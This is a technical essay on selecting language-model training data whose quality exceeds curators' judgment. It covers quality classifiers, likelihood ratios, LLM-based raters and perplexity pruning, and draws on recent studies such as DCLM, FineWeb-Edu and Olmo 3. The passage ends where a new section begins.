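# Selecting training data whose quality exceeds the selectors' ability to judge it

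## Why training data can be beyond its curators' judgment

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents, which largely determines what the model can do. Data selection means deciding which documents go into the collection and how often the model sees each one. The people or organisations who decide are the curators, and few of them decide by reading, because the collections run to trillions of words. Much of the text is also too specialised for any one team to grade, and some of it, increasingly text written by AI models, is better than the work of the people who would have to grade it. Curators therefore use rules instead of reading, and it is unclear how good those rules can be when nobody can check the results by reading them.

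### How a model learns from text

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are roughly chunks of words, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. The model takes a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text of n tokens measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that really followed:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

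Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the model's probability for the i-th token, given the ones before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens.

Training repeats one step many times. Each step computes the model's loss on a batch of text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to lower that loss. The rule for these adjustments doesn't depend on the text's quality. It is the same for a spam page and a physics lecture, so a model that sees a lot of spam becomes good at predicting spam.

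Developers track progress by measuring loss on text held out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and publishes his company's figures for a fixed sample of its code. From these, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity fell by roughly 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second. These figures cover only one company's code, and someone has to choose the text for any held-out set.

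Models are trained in stages, and curators choose data for each one. Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners released the data for every stage of training their Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. At this stage curators choose which documents to keep and set the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code and other sources. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents.

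After that, curators choose different kinds of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, so curators choose prompts and answers. In preference tuning, they choose pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, they choose only problems and a way to score answers. The model writes the answers itself, and training makes the ones that score well more likely, for instance because a verifier, such as a unit test, accepts them.

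Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would be too expensive. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 high-end processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Developers therefore compare datasets by training proxy models, which are small models that stand in for the large one. On some tests, however, a small model scores no better than chance whatever data it was trained on, so the Olmo team pooled related tests, devised substitute measures for small models and dropped some of the noisiest tests. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), finds limited and so far only empirical evidence on whether a dataset that gives better results on a small model also does so on a large one.

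### Scores and selections

Methods for choosing data vary widely, but *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides each of them into two parts. A utility function v(x) assigns a number to each text x. The function can be as crude as 1 if the text has more than ten tokens and 0 otherwise, or it can be the estimated likelihood that x is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses these numbers to build a dataset. It may keep every text that scores above 0.9, or sample at random with odds that rise with the score, so that a few pages unlike Wikipedia are included. It may also decide how many times to repeat a text. Curators usually chain several methods, with one removing whole documents, another stripping web-page clutter from those that remain, and a last one setting the data mixture.

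A good ranking is of little use with a bad cut-off, and there is no agreed way to set one. C4, an English web corpus, includes a page only if a classifier gave it at least a 99 per cent probability of being in English. Dolma, a later corpus, used a different classifier and a threshold of 50 per cent. Albalak and colleagues attribute the drift towards lower thresholds partly to larger models' need for more text.

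Deciding what v should measure is harder. Albalak and colleagues concede that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining data. They use the term for text that people wrote and probably edited, such as books, patents and journal articles, so their usage is based on where a text comes from. Xu and colleagues instead call an example high-quality for a given training run if using part of the budget on it improves the current model on the chosen objective. Under this definition, v depends on the model and the goal as well as on x. An arithmetic primer could be excellent data in the first week of training but waste computing time in the sixth.

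### Volume, expertise and superiority

The first obstacle to judging texts one by one is volume. Albalak and colleagues report that Common Crawl, the web archive from which most pretraining sets start, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was adding three to five billion a month. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250,000 years to read the 9-trillion-token Olmo pool. Even unusually open developers don't work page by page. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens by source dataset.

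Curators can assess a corpus that is too large to read by scoring a sample of it. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), which describes a small model, reports that two people scored samples of 385 examples from candidate datasets on yes-or-no criteria, because the whole corpus was too large to inspect by hand. The sample size comes from a standard formula, n = Z²p(1−p)/e², with Z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, p = 0.5 for an unknown proportion and e = 0.05 for the margin of error. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a larger corpus does not require a larger sample. Scoring 385 examples is enough to compare one dataset with another, but it does not show which of the unread documents to drop. A fault that affects one document in ten thousand has only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

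Curators also struggle to judge text in languages they don't read. ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, was filtered with a classifier that recognises 176 languages, and documents with confidence scores below a threshold were dropped. The right threshold differs between languages, so native speakers set each one, as Albalak and colleagues describe. An engineer who reads no Basque cannot tell whether a page with a middling score is good Basque or garbage. The method works as long as speakers are available, but thousands of languages are outside the classifier's range. FineWeb2, a more recent corpus, uses filter thresholds derived from each language's own text statistics, according to Xu and colleagues. This scales much better, but it removes the native speakers, the only people in the process who might have noticed that a threshold was wrong.

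Superiority, where the text is better than any available grader, is harder to picture, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The team collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, each with a known solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the team doubts that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The team converted the answers into numbers that are hard to guess and graded AI agents against the specialists' solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the team went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in their own work, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

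Suppose a developer had collected correct physics solutions as training data and used the specialists' original answers to decide which were correct. The developer would have discarded the correct solutions in which the model was ahead of the experts, and kept any that repeated an expert's mistake. The experts' errors were found because two answers disagreed and someone checked again, but when both answers are wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

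I would not stretch the case too far.

The specialists could see their errors once they had a reason to look, so they were able to understand Astra's answers even though they couldn't judge them correctly at first. The answers were also numbers, which makes disagreements easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues add, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details a physicist might find uninteresting. A model can calculate better than its graders and still have worse taste in problems, which is harder to check because there are no numbers to compare.

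These three problems need different remedies. If there is too much data to read, a model that copies a competent reader's verdicts is enough. If the curators lack expertise, they can find and pay a qualified reader. Neither remedy works when the data's quality exceeds what even the best available grader can judge, because a model that copies that grader's verdicts also copies the mistakes.

### Judging a text and judging its effect

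Curators who can judge whether a text is good still need to know whether training on it makes a better model. A text's quality and its usefulness for training are less closely related than one might expect.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets, asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to mark 499 random web documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people marked each document, and they agreed 71 per cent of the time on average. The project then tested how well various automatic filters matched the majority verdict, and how good a model each filter's selection produced. The filter that matched people best did not select the best training data. It asked a language model whether a document was useful, and given one document people liked and one they did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 82 per cent of the time. The model trained on its selection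 averaged about 28.5 per cent on benchmark tasks. Several simple word-based classifiers agreed with people less, at about 73 per cent, but their selections produced models that scored above 31 per cent.

These annotators were not laymen, and their instructions rightly asked about usefulness for training. But they judged only 499 documents, far too few to train a model on, so nobody tested training on documents that people had picked. The experiment shows only that, among these filters and for small models, agreeing with people did not make a filter better. The team guesses that human curators would assemble too uniform a collection, a fault no one can see in a single document.

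In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) selected web text to improve small models on SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Methods that look for text similar to the test picked sober prose about the Greek Old Testament and the Soviet high command, and the resulting models did no better than models trained on random pages. Their method instead estimates how training on each text changes the loss on the test. Among other things, it picked two pages that few curators would have kept: rambling advice on buying a sofa, and a dictionary entry that breaks down into lines like "There can be adventurer soils." The models trained on that selection did best.

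An effect of this kind has an exact definition. *OPUS* (2026), a method for choosing data during training, defines the utility of a batch S at step t as the drop in loss on a validation set after one update of the parameters θ:

U(S) = L(validation; θₜ) − L(validation; θₜ₊₁(S))

The value of adding one more text z is then U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S), which depends on what is already in the batch S. A second copy of an excellent page may add almost nothing, and curators could not discover this by reading the page alone, however carefully. The definition still relies on the curators' judgment, because they must choose the validation set.

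### What curators use instead

Every substitute for judgment works by a similar exchange. The curators give up a verdict on each text and supply something smaller or easier:

- Resemblance asks them for a reference set, a small collection they trust. A quality classifier then scores everything else by how much it looks like that collection.
- Difficulty asks for very little, since the score is the loss of some model on the text. The trouble is that noise is difficult too.
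- Measured effect needs a target set, the examples on which the model is supposed to improve, and a way to estimate what each text or source does to the loss there.
- Partial trust in weak labels means training a strong model on answers from a weaker teacher, known to be wrong in places, in the hope that the student ends up better than the teacher.
- Checking replaces the grader with a verifier. A proof checker can confirm a proof that its operators could neither have found nor followed.

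In a weak sense, these selection rules can pick out data better than their makers could recognise, because a classifier can find good pages among billions that nobody has opened. Its makers would still approve of most of those pages on sight. In a stronger sense, a rule would pick out good texts that its makers would reject, or could not rank, even after reading them. The sofa advice suggests that this can happen when a rule selects texts by their effect on a test, and the physics answers show how easily a rule built on expert verdicts can miss such texts.

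When two documents look equally good to every curator, the selection rule still gives them different scores, and the higher-scoring one goes in. Over billions of documents, those small differences tilt what the model learns towards some writers, subjects and habits of thought, even though no one chose to favour them.

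## Quality classifiers and what their scores measure

Quality classifiers now select the pages in most open web corpora. Curators supply examples of quality text and don't have to define quality. Training on the selected pages can even work better than training on the examples, though this has little to do with the classifier recognising good writing.

### From examples to a threshold

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, set out the standard procedure:

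1. Curators pick a reference set. Those in the study range from 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million mathematical web pages.
2. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in this study), so that similar documents get similar lists.
3. The curators take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the raw web pool, and train a binary classifier to tell which collection each one came from.
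4. The classifier gives every document x in the pool a score s(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that x came from the reference set.
5. The curators keep the top-scoring fraction k and discard the rest.

Nobody judges a single web page along the way. The only label in the training data is which collection a document came from.

Many curators merge steps 2 and 3 by using fastText, a simple classifier that works from words and short runs of words. It is less accurate than a classifier built on a language model but needs much less computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and laptops, estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU hours with a language-model classifier. With fastText, it takes under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 CPUs.

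### Which examples count as good

Early reference sets were made up of text that an editor would consider good. Meta filtered web pages for its first LLaMA model by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and Google used Wikipedia and books as references for PaLM. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, in 2020, also used a classifier, but it sampled pages at random, favouring those with high scores, instead of applying a fixed cut-off.

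In 2024 the DataComp-LM project changed the reference examples. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the reference set for the project's corpus, DCLM, combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, with top-voted answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to text that sounds like a helpful answer and does not specifically favor encyclopedic prose.

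FineWeb-Edu, from the same year, uses a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. Llama 3 70B rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A classifier with 110 million parameters, trained to reproduce those ratings, then scored the whole corpus, and FineWeb-Edu contains the pages that scored at least 3. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers, some for educational value and some for informativeness, and sorts pages into five tiers.

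Leading open datasets still use these designs or close variants, but the score now usually determines how often a page appears as well as whether it appears. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations to DCLM's reference set and divided the web pool into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each. In their example schedule, the bottom 40 per cent of a topic is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an educational-score threshold that tightens during training from the top 50 per cent of pages to the top 35. Developers using the same scores can still choose different cut-offs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports repeating the best Nemotron-CC tiers and leaving out the medium one, while Nvidia included the medium tier when training its own *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

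*MiniCPM4* tries to remove curators' taste from the choice of reference set. People still propose candidate sets, but the method tests each one by mixing it into the last 10 billion training tokens of a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter model. Candidates that improve the model's benchmark scores become the classifier's positive examples. A trial takes about 110 processor-hours, against 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The chosen candidates included both of DCLM's sources. Small models trained on the data the classifier selected averaged 45.9 per cent on English benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb, the larger corpus from which both selections were drawn.

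### The score is a ratio

Suppose the classifier in step 3 is as good as any classifier could be. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability density of document x in the reference set, and p_LQ(x) for its density in the web pool. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) Half the training documents came from each collection, so Bayes's rule gives

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

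Dividing top and bottom by p_LQ(x), and writing r(x) for the likelihood ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x), turns this into

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

The score increases with the likelihood ratio r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document scores high if it is common in the reference set relative to the web.

Suppose document A has a density of 0.010 in both the reference set and the pool. Its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5. Document B has a density of 0.002 in the reference set and 0.0002 in the pool, so its ratio is 10 and its score is about 0.91. The classifier ranks B well above A, although A is five times as likely to appear in the reference set. Text like A makes up much of what the curators said they trusted, but it is just as common on the open web, so it is no evidence of which collection a document came from.

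Any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.91 removes all documents like A, so a model trained on the remaining documents will predict a large part of the reference set poorly.

This derivation applies to classifiers that learn to separate two collections, like DCLM's. Classifiers that imitate ratings, like FineWeb-Edu's, estimate the rating a language model would give, and their errors come from a different source.

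### Better than the examples

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether real classifiers behave this way. They trained models of 350 million parameters on data selected from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. They used several reference sets and made the selection steadily stricter. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, generally rose as the selection tightened, except with the reference set of mathematical pages, where the strictest selection was probably too specialised.

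They also measured each model's loss on the reference set itself. If filtering worked by finding text like the examples, this loss should have fallen too. For every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions, it fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca (AI-written answers to instructions) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web text), the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filtering.

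Information theory explains what a rising loss means here. If a model fits its training data perfectly, its expected loss on the reference set is

H(D_HQ) + KL(D_HQ ‖ D_selected)

The entropy H depends only on the reference set, so it is the same for every selection. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the selected data are from the reference set. To the extent that the models fit their data, a rising loss therefore means stricter filtering moved the training data away from the reference set, even as test scores improved.

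To find out which examples the selections were missing, the team ran the classifier on KnowledgePile itself and split it into ten parts by score. As selection tightened, loss on the top-scoring tenth kept falling, while loss on the bottom tenth climbed sharply. In effect, the classifier had filtered its own reference set, dropping the examples that looked like ordinary web text. Those examples also seem to have been less useful. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

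A trusted reference set always contains some filler. Filler is also common on the web, so its likelihood ratio is low and the classifier gives it a low score, even if nobody has noticed it. Importance sampling, which picks web pages so that their overall distribution matches the reference set, copies the filler too. In a direct comparison, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering but worse test scores. Its test scores were higher only when the reference set was the test's own questions.

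The team then filtered twice. They first used OpenOrca as the reference set and kept the top 20 per cent of the web pool, which was enough text to train on without repeats. A model trained on this text reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. They then used this text as the reference set for a new classifier and trained a second model on the top 1 per cent of the new ranking. That model reached 53.8 per cent.

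So a classifier can select better training data than its reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. That reference set, however, was filtered web text rather than a hand-assembled collection. The better selection was also filtered much more strictly, and stricter filtering had already raised accuracy in the single-filter experiments. Some of the 3.7-point gain may therefore come from the stricter filtering rather than the second classifier.

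A quality classifier's scores depend on what distinguishes its reference set from the web. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web documents, so a classifier trained with OpenOrca as the reference set gave shorter documents higher scores. Changing the lengths of the positive examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the negative examples were matched in length to the positive ones.

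### Data-conditioning

If the score measured quality in some general sense, high-scoring text ought to be better to learn from even when a model is tested on low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Train one model on n examples from a dataset D_clean and another on n examples from D_dirty, then test both on D_dirty. The clean dataset is better "data-conditioned" if

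L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

where L is the loss and θ stands for each model's parameters after training. The model that trained on clean text has to predict dirty text at least as well as the model that trained on dirty text.

With perfect training, a model trained on the clean dataset could never predict D_dirty better than a model trained on D_dirty, because training on D_dirty would already find the parameters that predict it best. Real training stops well short of that point, and some data improve a model more than other data in the same number of steps.

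The definition gives sensible results when experimenters control data quality. The team made a series of datasets with increasing shares of documents whose tokens were in random order. Training on a less scrambled dataset mostly gave better predictions on a more scrambled one, although the completely unscrambled dataset was an exception. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could check it on small models with less compute.

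Classifier scores failed the same test. When the team divided web text into bands by its OpenOrca score, text from the middle of the range was better data-conditioned than both the bottom 30 per cent and the top 5 per cent.

This test is demanding, since a good chemistry textbook needn't make a model better at predicting forum chatter, and a filter can fail the test and still be useful. But the result does mean that the score can't be read as a position on a single scale from bad to good. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifier filtering is best understood as a way to bring training data closer to the benchmarks.

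DCLM's classifier gives very high scores to benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, hid questions from common benchmarks in a web corpus and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5 per cent. If test questions have leaked onto the web, a filter like this will keep them while discarding most other pages, so some of the measured benefit of filtering may come from leakage.

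### Removing rubbish and finding excellence

Likelihood ratios are much more reliable for bad text than for exceptional text. Spam, menus and product listings are common on the web and hardly occur in any reference set, so the classifier has plenty of examples to learn from and the ratio is near zero. Almost any design classifies these pages correctly.

An original proof or an expert's terse working notes may be rare in both collections. Both densities are then close to zero, and the classifier must estimate their ratio from very few examples. The score depends on whatever surface features the document happens to share with the reference set. If that set consists of chatbot answers and explanations for beginners, the expert's notes will probably score badly, however good they are.

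Consistent with this account, *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that several open corpora retain less than half of the high-quality writing on computing, mathematics and physics: about 43 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, 38 per cent in Olmo 3's web corpus, 36 per cent in DCLM and 26 per cent in Nemotron-CC. But the quality ratings are CuraWeb's own, and the classifiers don't cause all of the loss, because other steps in each pipeline also remove text.

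Classifiers based on quite different definitions of quality can also produce nearly the same results. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared a classifier built on DCLM's examples with one trained to reproduce a Llama model's ratings. Models trained on their selections averaged 51.37 and 51.28 per cent on benchmarks. This suggests that both classifiers mostly remove the same low-quality pages, rather than each finding a different kind of excellence, although a benchmark average can't show which pages they removed.

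Nait Saada and colleagues therefore advise curators to use filters to remove bad data at scale, not to select a tiny "golden" subset. Their own accuracy curves partly conflict with this advice, since strict selections usually did best on ARC-Easy. But strict selections would also do best if the top-ranked data were simply the data most similar to the test.

Curators can train a classifier on negative examples that are harder to distinguish from good text. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, replaced random negative examples with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages, such as repetitive instructions, tend to be fluent but not very useful. Using them as negatives improved results in French and Spanish. The classifier learns to separate better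 text from decent text instead of decent text from rubbish, but someone still has to supply examples of the better text.

### Language models as raters

Curators can also prompt a language model to judge each document. The simplest version, Ask-LLM, uses a yes-or-no question about whether the document is useful and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. In DataComp-LM, a filter of this kind matched human judgments best but did not select the best training data.

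QuRating, another 2024 method, asks for comparisons. A large model, the judge, reads two documents and picks the one that better meets a stated criterion, and a smaller model then learns to give single documents scores that reproduce those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that document j beats document i is

p(j beats i) = σ(s_j − s_i), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

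A lead of one point means that j wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the small model until these probabilities match the judge's preferences. The model can then score documents one at a time without the judge.

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to text that FineWeb-Edu had already accepted. GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts of up to 512 tokens on six criteria, including factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. The best model for scoring text agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7 per cent of new pairs. Scoring 322 million documents took about 2,300 processor-hours, and 16 per cent of the documents were above the median on all three named criteria.

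The team then trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The average score on nine benchmarks was 38.1 per cent with ordinary FineWeb-Edu as the web text and 39.0 per cent with the filtered text. A third run, in which the team had mistakenly set thresholds that were too strict about teaching structure, scored highest of the three at 39.6 per cent. The team ran each mixture only once, so the 0.6-point gap between the two filtered runs may be noise. Most of the improvement came from two benchmarks, and the MMLU score hardly changed.

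The figure of 91.7 per cent measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, not with the truth. Raters given similar instructions may also measure different things. None of the six new scores had a correlation above 0.33 with the original FineWeb-Edu score, and a linear combination of all six explained only 23 per cent of that score's variation. These figures are low partly because the documents had all passed the FineWeb-Edu filter already, so their FineWeb-Edu scores had less room to vary.

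### Educational, or just tidy?

A rating for educational value should depend on what a page teaches, not on how it is written. To test this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, sampled 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC, each named after the model whose ratings it copies.

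| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages let through after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or less and reached the usual threshold of 3 once rewritten. The paper's abstract reports the 7 per cent figure for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results show 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu and more than 7 only for the Mixtral classifier. The overall range of 5 to 7 per cent holds either way. Average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

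Some of this rise may be deserved. A rewrite that removes clutter and orders the facts can make a page easier to learn from, and a language model may add or drop information despite its instructions. Still, thousands of pages went from rejected to accepted even though the rewriting did not change how much their original writers knew.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the language model that supplied the ratings. They chose 100 documents from those whose scores had changed most, and three master's students rated each one using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. That is a large gap on a five-point scale, but the documents were chosen because the classifier was unstable on them, so the gap doesn't measure the average error across the corpus.

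Other evidence suggests that classifier scores depend heavily on form. After training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* had begun, Nvidia's team discovered that the Nemotron-CC classifiers were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday chat. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a French classifier, and a model trained on its selection was slightly more accurate on average. The rankings may agree because good writing has features that carry over between languages, or because the reference sets in all these languages shared formats, such as question-and-answer templates. Turki and colleagues could not tell which.

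### Copies of copies

A large model is too slow to rate a whole corpus, so curators train a smaller model to copy its ratings, and sometimes train an even smaller one to copy that model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, gives figures for each step. A language model rated about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A mid-sized Turkish model trained on those ratings matched them exactly 70.7 per cent of the time and came within one point 93.9 per cent of the time, but it processed only about 97 documents a second. The team then trained a fastText classifier on 480,000 of the mid-sized model's keep-or-discard decisions. The classifier agreed with the mid-sized model on 94.4 per cent of new documents and ran about 90 times faster.

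The report describes this as a speed-up with no loss of accuracy, but the 94.4 per cent measures agreement with the mid-sized model, which often disagreed with the language model's exact ratings. None of these percentages would show whether the copies had learned the language model's mistakes.

Better raters may still help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a classifier trained on several hundred thousand verdicts from a strong language model. The team compared it with DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers on a small set of deliberately tricky pages, such as well-written ones about taboo subjects, that people had labelled good or bad. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a good page above a bad one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. DCLM's classifier scored 65 per cent, FineWeb-Edu's 52 and the new one 91.

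In this case, the classifier that agreed more with judgment also gave better training results. Reflection used each classifier to divide the same web text into quality tiers, then trained models of several sizes on the results. A model trained with DCLM's rankings needed about 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text as one trained with the new classifier's rankings.

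DataComp-LM had found no such link between agreement and usefulness. The results may differ because DataComp-LM scored its models on benchmarks, while Reflection measured loss on its own selection of web text and compared classifiers that were very far apart in agreement. Even there the link was loose, since DCLM's classifier beat FineWeb-Edu's on the tricky pages but lost to it on a random sample of the web.

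### When filtering stops paying

If filters mainly remove rubbish, their value depends on how much harm rubbish does. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that rubbish does very little harm given enough computing power. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and filtered them in five ways, from a light filter for repetition to the full DCLM pipeline, which kept only 2.1 per cent. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped, and compared the lowest loss reached with each.

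Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The loss was averaged over three collections of cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu, so training on raw web pages helped the larger models more even at predicting text that a filter had selected. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models in most cases, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page.

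The full DCLM filter left only about 14 million tokens in this experiment, which is very little to learn from, but losing data is an inherent drawback of filtering. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake training on a moderately filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Below that scale, filtering saves a great deal of computing.

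It is less clear how strict a filter should be as scale increases. Reflection got its best results by keeping the top three of twenty quality tiers in its smallest experiments and the top six in its largest, and it kept the top nine for the final model. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend and found none distinguishable from noise.

Mohri and colleagues do expect lasting harm from one kind of text, false statements that look just like good text. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They checked web pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it, so such text seems fairly rare. But quality classifiers offer little protection against it, because a false page in clean encyclopedic prose is likely to score high.

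## Selecting by difficulty, and telling hard text from noise

Curators can score each text by a language model's loss on it, instead of comparing it with a reference set. This takes one pass of the model over the text and doesn't require curators to decide what good writing is.

But a model can have a high loss on a research paper because it hasn't learned the field, or on a page of random characters because there is nothing to learn. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, call separating hard examples from noisy ones a fundamental, unsolved problem. It matters most to curators who want text whose quality they can't judge themselves, because a model will probably predict such text badly too.

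### Perplexity pruning

Perplexity pruning uses a small model to choose training data for a larger one. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) split a dataset at random into two parts, trained a small reference model on the first and computed its perplexity on every document in the second. They ranked these documents by perplexity and kept a fixed share from the bottom, middle or top. They then trained a larger model on what they kept.

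The reference model had 125 million parameters, and the final models had 1 or 3 billion. Keeping half of the documents worked best, but which half depended on the dataset. It was the half with the highest perplexity for the Pile, a collection of 22 sources with about 16 per cent general web text, and the middle half for Dolma, which is about 81 per cent Common Crawl. This is probably because an unpredictable document in a curated collection is often just unfamiliar, while one from the raw web may well be garbage. Ankner and colleagues warn that the best rule for one dataset can be harmful when applied to another.

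The scores below are averages over 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The last column covers only the tasks that test symbolic problem solving.

| Dataset and model size | All tasks: unpruned → pruned | Symbolic tasks: unpruned → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 13.73 → 15.62 | 3.53 → 3.36 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 18.63 → 20.67 | 4.88 → 2.91 |
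| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.84 → 15.35 | 3.58 → 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.20 → 19.79 | 4.40 → 3.30 |

A small model can therefore choose useful data for a model 24 times its size. On the Pile, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on pruned data matched the unpruned model's final score in 1.45 times fewer steps. However, symbolic problem solving got worse in all four comparisons. These scores are close to guessing and the team ran each experiment only twice, but the decline is consistent. A curator who looked only at the average score would miss it. One possible reason is that code and worked arithmetic are repetitive, so they have low perplexity and both rules discard a lot of them.

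Pruning also made the 1-billion-parameter models worse at predicting held-out text from the original datasets. Perplexity on the Pile's test text rose from 7.83 to 8.51, even though the benchmark average improved. Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar pattern with strict quality classifiers.

This makes an earlier study of the same method harder to interpret. *When Less is More* (2023) compared reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters and concluded that larger ones rank data better. Ranking with the 52-billion-parameter model improved the trained model's perplexity by 2.2 per cent over the best result with the smallest reference model. That is a modest gain from a reference model about 400 times larger, and Ankner and colleagues found that perplexity could move in the opposite direction to benchmark scores.

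The advantage of pruning may also shrink with longer training. When Ankner and colleagues trained the smaller models on five times as much text, the gain on the Pile barely changed, but the gain on Dolma fell from 1.51 points to 0.84. When text was scarce, pruning helped only if training required no more than two passes over the full dataset, or four over the half that pruning kept.

### Subtracting what a model cannot learn

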